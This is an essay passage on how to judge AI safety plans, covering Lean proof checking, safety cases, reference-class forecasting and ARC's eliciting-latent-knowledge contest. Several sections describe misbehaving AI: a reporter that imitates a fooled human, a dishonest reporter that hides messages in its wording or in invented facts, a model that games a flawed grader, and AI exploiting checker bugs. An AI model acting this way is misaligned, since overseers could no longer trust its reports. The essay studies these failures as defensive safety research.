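*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are usually too many steps to check by hand, so software checks them. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians.

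On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It came as 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. A day later, Lean's users and the contributors to Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this:

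- The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

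Within hours of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) published the results of one set of checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written checker went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

The number of checkers matters because a checker can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, including some in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner has not seen one do so unasked. In response, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers. Breitner built one with a formal proof that it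 cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. It was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, so nobody had to defer to Alpöge, the AI system or a panel of referees. People still have to trust the statement and the checkers, but both are far smaller than the proof, and many people with no stake in the result have examined them.

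### What a proof about a safety plan leaves open

Even in mathematics, a valid proof can be a proof of the wrong thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement, because it can't check whether this is the theorem the person meant to write.

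Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so. Other statements are hard to check because they are long. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

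A safety plan's formal statement also has to match the world. In the algebra for the admission penalty, a "mistake" is whatever the grader would mark as one. If the grader's answer key is wrong, a model can get a perfect score by apologising for correct answers.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined this kind of mismatch in three software systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Each system had a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the study still found 16 bugs. Two were in the specifications, three in the verification tools, and eleven in the ordinary code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One system's proved design assumed a reliable network, but the code around it sent data by a method that can lose or repeat messages, so a single lost message could permanently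 hide an update from some users.

In more than eight months, the team found no bugs in the part that the proofs covered, although mature systems without proofs have many bugs there. The proofs also helped show where to look for the remaining problems. Tests aimed only at the boundary between proved and unproved code detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

A test from April 2026 had a similar result. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes having an AI agent attack a file-compression program. The program's proof guaranteed that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it would return the original. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up if it learned that the code had a proof. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own code. But a 156-byte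 file whose header gave a size of several exabytes could crash the program, because nobody had proved anything about the part that reads headers. The agent also found a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

Plans for AI systems will often have a small part that is proved and a large part that is not. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks, since people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software. An author may be able to prove something about the scoring rule but still have to rely on experiment and argument for the trained model.

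### Is it easier to check a plan than to invent one?

Where there is no proof, somebody has to judge the argument. Those who do, such as funders and regulators, usually could not have invented the plan themselves. They can still judge it if checking an idea is easier than coming up with it, but AI safety researchers disagree about how far that is true.

John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample from computing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Wentworth suspects that people think checking is generally easier than solving because they generalize from problems such as finding a password, where an answer is easy to check.

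Several people replied that a checker doesn't have to deal with every program. If it is unclear whether a program will stop, the checker can ask for a simpler one or for a proof that it stops, and can reject any proof that is too hard to follow. One commenter argued that an expert may take weeks to find a security hole in software, but other people can usually confirm it quickly once someone has pointed it out. This commenter had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought that even laypeople could soon recognise the tricks once they knew where to look.

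The other side answered that confirming one flaw is very different from confirming that there are none. One commenter argued that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that if missing one were punishable by death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Someone replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either.

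Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which traces most of his disagreement with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano to how easy checking is. Christiano has summarised his view as "verification is easier than generation". Wentworth suspects that Christiano believes the stronger claim that checking is generally easy, and argues against it using everyday products. Someone may own a desk and screen for years before working out that the position of the desk and screen is causing neck pain. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

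Christiano did not reply, but people who know his views objected that Wentworth had misdescribed them. One pointed out that "checking is easier than inventing" and "checking is easy" are different claims. The desk is evidence against the second. It would be evidence against the first only if building a better desk from scratch were easier than noticing what was wrong with this one. Wentworth then argued more narrowly that if people's survival depends on an AI system having some property that is hard to check, they cannot safely leave it to someone else, however easy everything else is to check. One of his examples is whether the system is strategically deceiving people.

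Sending back unclear work does not catch arguments that seem clear but are wrong. The many ciphers that looked secure until they were broken suggest that informal arguments often persuade people despite hidden flaws. Putting an argument into mathematics removes some of these flaws, but someone still has to argue informally that the mathematical terms match the real things. Wentworth gives the example of an AI system that hands him a formal proof that one fridge is best by his own long-term values. He could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

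The replies to Wentworth justify expecting whoever proposes a safety plan to make it clear. A funder need not be able to judge every possible plan, and can reasonably refuse one that is too vague or complicated to check, though this will exclude some sound plans whose authors cannot explain them simply. Wentworth's side explains why a clear plan with no known flaws may still be unsound, and why a single essential step that nobody can check leaves the whole plan in doubt. With the admission penalty, a funder can send back steps 2, 3 and 5 until each has a definite test. Sending back step 4 achieves less, because rewording it won't let anyone mark mistakes that nobody can find.

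### Safety cases

Engineers already have a format for arguments of this kind, called the safety case. It splits the main claim into smaller ones and sets out the evidence for each. Writers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and test results or other data at the bottom. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) lists aviation and autonomous vehicles among the other fields that use it.

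The table for the admission penalty would make a reasonable first draft of a safety case. The main claim would be that users will not act on the model's undetected mistakes, and the five steps would be the claims beneath it. The author would attach new results to the steps they support. A safety case can also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. Under step 4, one defeater might be that the model has only learned which kinds of mistakes its graders look for. The author would write an answer next to it, or note that there is none yet. Readers can then see which objections the author has considered and whether a new experiment affects any of them.

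Joshua Clymer, who led early work on safety cases for AI, said in the survey *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* that he expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking. Working on one made him consider faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear once millions of people use a system. He concluded that developers may need a variety of AI models that are unlikely to fail in the same way, an idea he says he would not otherwise have considered.

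There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say so, although they work in the field, and they cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that safety cases may do harm even apart from their cost. The survey quotes Buhl and colleagues, who say practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. But practitioners rarely see what would have happened without one.

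Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think that AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. They list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk. AI researchers have mostly written theirs for finished models about to go into use. Such a case amounts to a claim that the model is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Critics call a safety case "paper safety" when it merely approves what a company has already decided.

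This criticism applies to the admission penalty. If its author starts the document after training, it will probably describe the scoring rule that succeeded and leave out the ones that failed. An author who starts beforehand can record the algebra for step 1 as a hazard that the training has to address. But the older industries also have standards that set out the requirements engineers must meet. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI has no equivalent yet, so an author who copies the whole procedure still has to decide what counts as safe enough.

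The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing a safety case harms researchers' judgement because it makes them look for reasons why a model is safe. He expects the effect to be worse in a company that would release the model anyway and wants to look good. He would instead have companies publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. Independent experts would review these reports.

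A reader of Redwood Research's blog replies that a new name will not change much, since people who would leave dangers out of a safety case would also leave them out of a risk report. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies more to poor safety cases than to the method itself.

Greenblatt himself discusses a third reply, which concerns the burden of proof. Evidence about new AI systems will be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for bad news. A company writing a risk report might then find no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to go ahead. If it had to write a safety case instead, it would fail to show that its system was safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers. He doubts that requiring safety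 cases would work in practice, because he expects companies to write bad ones and does not think a bad one would make anybody act.

Nobody seems to have compared the two formats in an experiment. The study by Trouche and colleagues gives Greenblatt some indirect support, since people were more lenient with arguments they believed were their own. So the person who proposed the admission penalty could write the case for it, while a colleague writes the defeaters and decides when the proposer has answered them.

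## Setting a starting probability from similar past proposals

A plan's probability of being sound after a test depends partly on its probability before the test, as with the drawer of batteries. Suppose the model trained with the admission penalty admits nine in ten of its mistakes, which meets the plan author's target, and that this result has a likelihood ratio of 4. That result would raise a 1 per cent chance that the plan is sound to about 4 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance to 80 per cent.

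The usual way to find a starting probability is to see how similar ideas turned out. Psychologists and planners have studied this method mainly for forecasting the cost and length of projects.

### Choosing a class and adjusting for the case

Daniel Kahneman worked with a team of academics and teachers on a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the project would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the result. The expert had known about the earlier teams but had not thought of them when guessing.

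In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of past cases. They called this the inside view, which bases a forecast on the details of the plan itself. The outside view starts with the results of similar ventures. Writing in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman compares the outside view to guessing a woman's height. Someone who knows only which city she lives in would guess the average for women there, then guess higher after learning that her son is the centre of his school basketball team. Kahneman also says that the expert's forecast was surely accurate by luck. He claims only that a well-chosen class of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies.

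The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) sets out a formal version, called reference class forecasting, in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*:

1. Find a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how often each outcome occurred in that class.
3. Compare the new project with the class to find its most likely outcome.

Britain has used the method for large transport projects since 2004. Planners add a percentage, called an uplift, to their estimated cost. In a class of 172 completed road projects, an uplift of 15 per cent would have given an even chance of staying within budget, and 32 per cent a four-in-five chance. For rail, the figures were 40 and 57 per cent.

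The first recorded use of this method was on an Edinburgh tram line. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added a quarter for risk, bringing the total to about £320 million. Reviewers applied the rail uplifts and calculated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million a four-in-five chance. The rules allowed a smaller uplift if there was strong evidence that the planners had reduced the risks, but the reviewers found little such evidence.

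Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, recommend moving an intuitive estimate towards the average for similar past projects, and moving it further when such estimates have been less reliable. Suppose similar tunnels cost £700 million on average, an engineer expects this one to cost £400 million, and such estimates have had a correlation of 0.6 with final costs. A simple correction moves the forecast 60 per cent of the way from the average to the engineer's estimate, which gives £520 million. If the correlation were zero, the forecast would stay at £700 million. People who write safety plans have rarely had the chance to learn whether their hunches are right, so a hunch should not move the estimate far from the average for similar past plans.

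Adjusting also lets people bring their optimism back in. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns of this and recommends adjusting only when strong evidence shows that a project differs from past ones.

### How much accuracy the method adds

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, looked at 39 large British transport projects approved after the government introduced the method. On average, they went 5 per cent over budget. An earlier government review of 50 public projects had found an average overrun of 38 per cent.

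Some of this improvement is automatic, because an uplift makes a budget easier to keep to. The earlier review also covered more than transport. Park therefore made a second comparison, with 68 American projects whose planners had not used the method. The British budgets were supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of being enough, and 62 per cent of the projects stayed within them. The American budgets were supposed to have a 70 per cent chance, but only 53 per cent of the projects did. The American budgets had the larger safety margin, so the uplift alone cannot explain why the British ones did better. The study left out cancelled projects, which may have been among the worst.

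Although the average improved, individual British projects still finished from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over. The method corrected a general tendency to underestimate costs, but it could not predict which projects would go over budget.

Most other comparisons also favour the method. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on it. One study of 420 completed buildings in Turkey found that it improved cost forecasts. Another found that it worked best early in a project, while other statistical methods did better once the design was finished. A study of Icelandic transport found no clear reason to adopt it, possibly because forecasts there were already fairly accurate.

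There is less evidence that the outside view improves forecasts of events that either happen or don't, such as a candidate winning an election. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, published by AI Impacts, describes a randomised trial of a one-hour training module for forecasters. People who took the module made more accurate forecasts, but it also covered probability and common biases, so the outside view may explain only part of the improvement.

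These studies support using past cases to correct optimism, especially when there are many cases and everyone agrees on what counts as success. None of them tested whether the method can predict if a new safety idea will work.

### One plan in several classes

A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, which all have different death rates. Philosophers call the question of which rate to use the "reference class problem." Narrowing the class to 60-year-old smokers who run marathons makes it more relevant but leaves fewer cases, and adding more details eventually leaves only one person.

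Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise for other accounts of probability, not only for those that define it as a frequency. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a reply from 2025, argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions from plenty of data. But it accepts that no finite amount of data can settle the matter for every possible way of dividing up the cases. Someone judging a single safety plan has very little data.

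The choice of class matters even in a well-studied field. The British transport rules treat guided buses on wheels as road projects and those on tracks as rail projects. A scheme with an estimated cost of £100 million would need £115 million as a road project, or £140 million as a rail project, for an even chance of staying within budget.

The differences are much larger for the admission penalty. The class closest in subject is the entries to a contest that the Alignment Research Center held in early 2022. Entrants proposed ways to make an AI model report honestly what it knows, and none of the 197 entries solved the problem. Drug candidates are another possible class, because they too are promising but unproven remedies.

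One could also count the plan as an attempt on an open problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI system's results on 372 open mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 it had been given. An optimist might even compare the plan to large transport projects, since they are also technical plans whose designers promise a result.

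| Class | Record | Starting probability | After a result with a likelihood ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest entries on honest AI models | 0 of 197 solved the problem | 0.5% | 2% |
| Psychiatric drugs entering human trials | 6.2% can expect approval | 6.2% | 21% |
| Open mathematical problems given to an AI system | Results on 372 of about 4,000 | 9.3% | 29% |
| All drugs entering human trials | 9.6% can expect approval | 9.6% | 30% |
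| Large British transport projects | 62% stayed within budget | 62% | 87% |

So two people could agree about the experiment, yet one could give the plan a 2 per cent chance of being sound and the other 87 per cent.

Transport projects are a poor comparison because they mostly use familiar technology, and because a road can stay within budget without being safe. A drug has already passed laboratory and animal tests when human trials begin, while the admission penalty is still only an idea, so the penalty's chance of success is probably lower than a drug's. The mathematical figure depends on which problems OpenAI chose, since OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 per cent.

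The contest is closest in subject, but its standard was stricter because the organisers wanted a method that would work in the worst case. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), the Alignment Research Center said it could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of, and that these failures might or might not happen in practice. The admission penalty only has to work under its stated conditions, so an idea that failed the contest might still be sound by that narrower standard.

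A starting range of about 0.5 to 10 per cent therefore seems reasonable. Anyone who needs a single number can take a weighted average, which is 2.2 per cent with 70 per cent of the weight on the contest and 30 per cent on psychiatric drugs. Most of that figure comes from the drugs, despite their smaller weight, so it is worth checking whether they belong in the comparison.

### When nothing in the class has worked

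The next entry could succeed even though none of the contest's 197 entries has. If one entry in a thousand were sound, a contest of this size would produce no successes about 82 per cent of the time.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to make an estimate from such a record. Before seeing any results, treat every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Then weight each possible rate p by the chance that it would produce 197 failures in a row, which is (1 − p)¹⁹⁷. The average of the weighted rates is 1/199, or about 0.5 per cent. For s successes in n attempts, the general rule is

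estimated success rate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

The success rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent without making the record very surprising. At that rate, 197 failures in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.985¹⁹⁷ is about 0.05. Statisticians call 1.5 per cent the 95 per cent upper limit. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

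Laplace's estimate depends on his starting assumption, which is generous because it gives an even chance that more than half of all attempts succeed. A common alternative, from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the record, which gives an estimate of 0.25 per cent. The record cannot show which assumption is better. If it contains no successes, it also cannot show whether the problem is very hard or has no solution.

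Many of the 197 entries were probably related, though both estimates treat them as separate attempts. The organisers published discussion of the problem while the contest was running, and people built on one another's ideas. In a comment on *ELK first round contest winners*, one prize winner estimated that they would have been half as likely to think of their idea without an earlier comment by another entrant, Scott Viteri, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize. In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, someone else posted two rough proposals that the organisers thought their existing counterexamples already covered.

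If five entries are versions of one idea and all fail because of the same flaw, they are closer to one failure than to five. The table shows how the estimates change with the number of independent ideas.

| Independent ideas, all unsuccessful | Laplace's estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 197 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |

Nobody seems to have counted the independent ideas in the contest. One way to do so would be to group the entries that fail for the same reason. Even this rough count would be better than treating every entry as a new idea.

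Counting duplicates properly raises the estimate for a new idea, but it doesn't help a plan that is itself a duplicate. If the admission penalty were a version of a failed proposal, the flaw in that proposal would matter far more than the success rate of the whole class. The penalty's author should therefore read the old proposals before calculating anything from them.

### Disagreements about the choice of class

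People can choose whichever class of past proposals gives the answer they want. Whoever proposed the admission penalty could compare it with drugs, and a critic could compare it with the contest entries. Both could defend their choices, and the calculation would make either opinion look more objective than it is.

It helps if someone with no stake in the plan chooses the classes before looking up their records. It also helps to say in advance what makes two cases similar. In *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed 76 project managers about what makes ordinary projects similar. Safety researchers could compare plans by their aim, how much testing they have had, or which unproved assumption they depend on.

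People need to agree on one class of past proposals only when different parts of the probability range would lead to different decisions. Suppose the starting range is 0.5 to 10 per cent, and it becomes 2 to 30 per cent after the experiment. At either end of the new range, a hospital should not depend on the admission penalty, but a funder might pay for another cheap experiment.

Some critics object to the method itself. Cantarelli and colleagues describe work by Peter Love and others, who argue that complexity and uncertainty explain large overruns better than a general bias towards optimism does. Another criticism is that past results show how often projects went wrong but not why. This matters for safety plans because someone who knows why earlier plans failed can check whether a new one has the same weakness. A base rate is useful mainly before that check has been done.

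In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term "outside view" and naming the actual method instead. He lists many different things that people call taking the outside view, including counting how often similar events occurred, extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound strange.

Someone who says "the outside view is against the admission penalty" may mean that 197 similar proposals failed, or that two respected colleagues dislike it. The failed proposals give a base rate, which other people can check by looking at the list. Neither the colleagues' dislike nor an analogy with one famous failure gives a base rate.

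A harder objection is that a truly new idea may have no fair comparison class. Flyvbjerg accepts that good comparisons are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes with no historical precedent. But he points out that many projects are new only to the people planning them. Cantarelli and colleagues discuss "uniqueness bias", the belief that one's own project is too different for past cases to matter. An author who claims that a plan is too different should be able to name the difference and explain why it removes the cause of the earlier failures.

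Even when a whole plan has no good precedent, some of its steps may have one. The fifth step of the admission penalty relies on people acting on warnings, and hospitals have years of experience with automatic warnings that staff learn to ignore. There may be no comparable record for the fourth step, in which the model admits mistakes that nobody can detect. The starting probability for that step should be a wide range until someone finds better evidence.

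### When a class goes stale

A base rate is useful only while the conditions that produced it last. Building methods change slowly, but the UK government has still reviewed the evidence behind its transport uplifts, in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. In mathematics, a reference class that had been reliable for generations went out of date within months.

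Before 2026, anyone who heard of a new proof of a famous conjecture had good reason to expect a mistake. Even Michael Atiyah, one of the most honoured mathematicians of his time, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2018 that other mathematicians did not accept. Successful solutions were rare. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, AI Impacts suggested that the time mathematicians took to solve past conjectures might help predict progress on similar theoretical problems in AI.

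OpenAI's release in October 2026 was an exception to that record. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of the 372 results and repaired 14 others, according to Leech and colleagues, who add that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof. One result ruled out exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis in a large part of the region where they might have existed. Tim Santens, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), wrote that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". A proof of the full hypothesis followed in November.

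By early December, AI systems and people working with them had solved many of the best-known open problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. That is more than sixty times the earlier yearly rate.

Someone who still used the old record in November would have given the Riemann proof far too low a starting probability, but a strong check would soon have corrected the mistake. Suppose they started at 1 in 10,000, then learned that the proof had passed a check that a true proof always passes and a false one passes once in a million times. The probability would rise to 99 per cent. The checks on a safety plan are usually much weaker, so an outdated base rate can affect the final judgement far more.

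Whether a class is out of date depends on whether the causes of its old record still hold. Most claimed proofs used to fail because people made mistakes that they could not find themselves. AI systems that are good at mathematics, together with software that checks every step, changed that for many problems. An amateur's unchecked proof may still belong to the old class, even if it appeared in December 2026.

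The contest entries from 2022 may also be out of date, but it is less clear whether they make the starting probability too high or too low. Authors now have AI systems that can help them find flaws and run experiments, which should improve some plans. The same systems make it easy to write many persuasive but unsound plans, and people have nothing like a proof checker to filter them out. So the number of proposals could grow quickly without a larger share of them being sound.

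A few recent cases can be more informative than a long record from different conditions. Suppose two of the next ten proposals for honest AI models turned out to be sound. If we added all ten to the old contest, the record would be 2 successes in 207 attempts, and Laplace's rule would give the next proposal a 1.4 per cent chance of being sound. If we counted only the ten new proposals, the rule would give it a 25 per cent chance. But ten cases are few, and someone who wants a high number could always find a reason to start counting just before a success. The case for using only the new proposals would be much stronger if people had named the change that made the old record obsolete before they saw how the ten turned out.

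## Looking for counterexamples before building anything

The simplest way to find a flaw in a plan is to look for a counterexample, a specific situation in which people follow the plan and the harm still happens. This takes only time and paper, so people can do it before they build anything. A base rate can't show whether a particular plan has a flaw, because it only measures how often similar plans have worked.

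### The builder and the breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, has turned this search into a routine. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe it as a game between a builder, who proposes plans, and a breaker, who tries to defeat them. Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a way to train an AI system.
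2. The breaker describes a possible world in which the training might fail, including how the system works inside.
3. The builder says what a well-trained system would do in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad system that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder argues that the breaker's story could not happen, or drops the proposal and makes a new one.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker has to find another counterexample. The breaker only has to show that the imagined world is possible, not that it is likely.

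The same person can propose a method and look for ways it fails. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) says his research mostly alternates between thinking of a plausible method and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. When another researcher, Rohin Shah, asked how convincing a failure story has to be, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows it isn't.

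In one of Christiano's examples, the builder's defence worked at first. The proposal was to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts events well. In his failure story, an AI system predicts everything by simulating atoms and never learns how atoms relate to the things people care about. He then noticed that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the proposal failed in the same way when he replaced the atoms with simpler concepts that were still alien to humans, so his objection was right even though the details of the first story were wrong.

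The game can end well in two ways. The builder may arrive at a precise method that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments. Or the failure stories may share a cause, which would help explain why every proposal fails.

### The diamond and the camera

ARC has used the game mainly on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the subject of its 2022 contest. ELK is the problem of getting an AI system to tell people what it knows, even when they cannot check its answers.

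Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system controls the vault's locks and traps. Its predictor works out what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system chooses actions that lead to videos people would like. Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. In Astral Codex Ten's version, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), somebody tapes a photo of the diamond over the camera lens, so the video looks perfect while a thief walks out with the diamond.

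The predictor must have taken the photo into account to predict what the camera would show. So people might train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But they can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of those right. An honest reporter would translate what the predictor has computed, while a "human simulator" would predict what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when people are fooled, which is when an honest answer matters most. If the people who label the training videos make even one mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

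A builder might suggest letting someone operate the vault in secret and label the videos afterwards. An operator who taped up the photo knows the diamond is gone, so a reporter that repeats what viewers believe would lose points. The breaker can reply that the reporter might simulate a more careful viewer, who checks for every trick a human operator could invent. That reporter would score perfectly in training but miss any trick that depends on facts no human knows.

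Another proposal is to alter the predictor and penalise any reporter that keeps answering as if nothing had changed. Astral Codex Ten suggests a similar test for someone who claims to translate Chinese, which is to secretly give them a recording in Klingon. If the translation sounds as fluent as ever, the translator is making it up. But a human simulator could pass this test by memorising what the normal predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers whenever it sees a different one.

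In a counterexample to an ELK proposal, the system must understand the question, give a clearly wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know" and leave the final decision to human judgement. They argue that this has not mattered much so far, because the proposals they considered failed in cases that left little room for doubt.

### The contest

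For the contest, ARC invited the public to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the known counterexamples, and ARC offered at least $5,000 for any proposal that could handle them all, so that the breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat it. A proposal could win without solving the problem. The prize was $50,000 for an idea that was new to ARC and especially promising or hard to break.

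This rule let ARC run a contest on a problem nobody knew how to solve, because the judges only had to decide whether an objection already on the list defeated an entry, not whether the entry would work.

According to *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC grouped the main proposals by the counterexamples that defeated them, and these groups covered about 90 per cent of the entries.

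### An entry that required continuity

Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest award listed in *ELK first round contest winners*. Marks proposed that the reporter's answers should be continuous, meaning that they should change only a little when the world changes a little.

Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond while covering the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond in place. The screen takes a second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, then a quarter, and so on. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine attempts. In the tenth, the screen goes up entirely between two frames, so a person watching the video sees nothing wrong.

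The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and an honest reporter would say both times that the diamond is gone. A human simulator would say that it is gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth. It looks as if trainers could catch the human simulator without knowing where the diamond is, by penalising any reporter whose answers change sharply between nearly identical situations.

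To do this, they need a measure of how similar two situations are. The obvious choice is to compare the predictor's internal states, the sets of numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. A simple penalty for two states would be

penalty = difference between the reporter's answers / distance between the predictor's states

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Its states for "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" differ by one short word, so the distance between them is small. An honest reporter has to change its answer from yes to no, so it gets a large penalty. If the camera shows a diamond in both cases, the human simulator answers yes both times and gets no penalty. The penalty therefore favours the human simulator, which it was meant to rule out.

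The builder could require the predictor to represent the world more smoothly. ARC doubted that this is always possible, because the world itself can change abruptly. A tiny change in a ball's momentum can decide which side of an edge it falls on, and so where it is a few seconds later. ARC had not found any definition of continuity under which the honest reporter is reliably the smoother one.

The counterexample shows that Marks's proposal depends on the assumption that small changes inside the predictor correspond to small changes in the world, even though real predictors may not store their knowledge as sentences. Someone who wanted to use the proposal on a particular AI system could test that assumption. So a counterexample can be useful even if it never happens, because it reveals a condition the plan's author had not stated.

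### How far the judges could be objective

Anyone can check whether the sentence counterexample works without trusting ARC. Deciding which entries deserved prizes was harder. ARC admitted that it made "many fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made mistakes that it had no time to correct. It also warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign that an idea lacked value.

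Many of these decisions depended on whether a counterexample was new. Some entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for giving answers that help another AI system. A dishonest reporter could defeat this by hiding messages in its choice of words. ARC thought such a channel would nearly always exist, so entries that failed this way received only an honourable mention. Other entrants limited how the reporter could phrase its answers. To defeat those, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide messages in invented facts that nobody could check, such as what was happening on the far side of the moon. Because this was an extra assumption, those entries won prizes. Someone else could reasonably have judged these entries differently.

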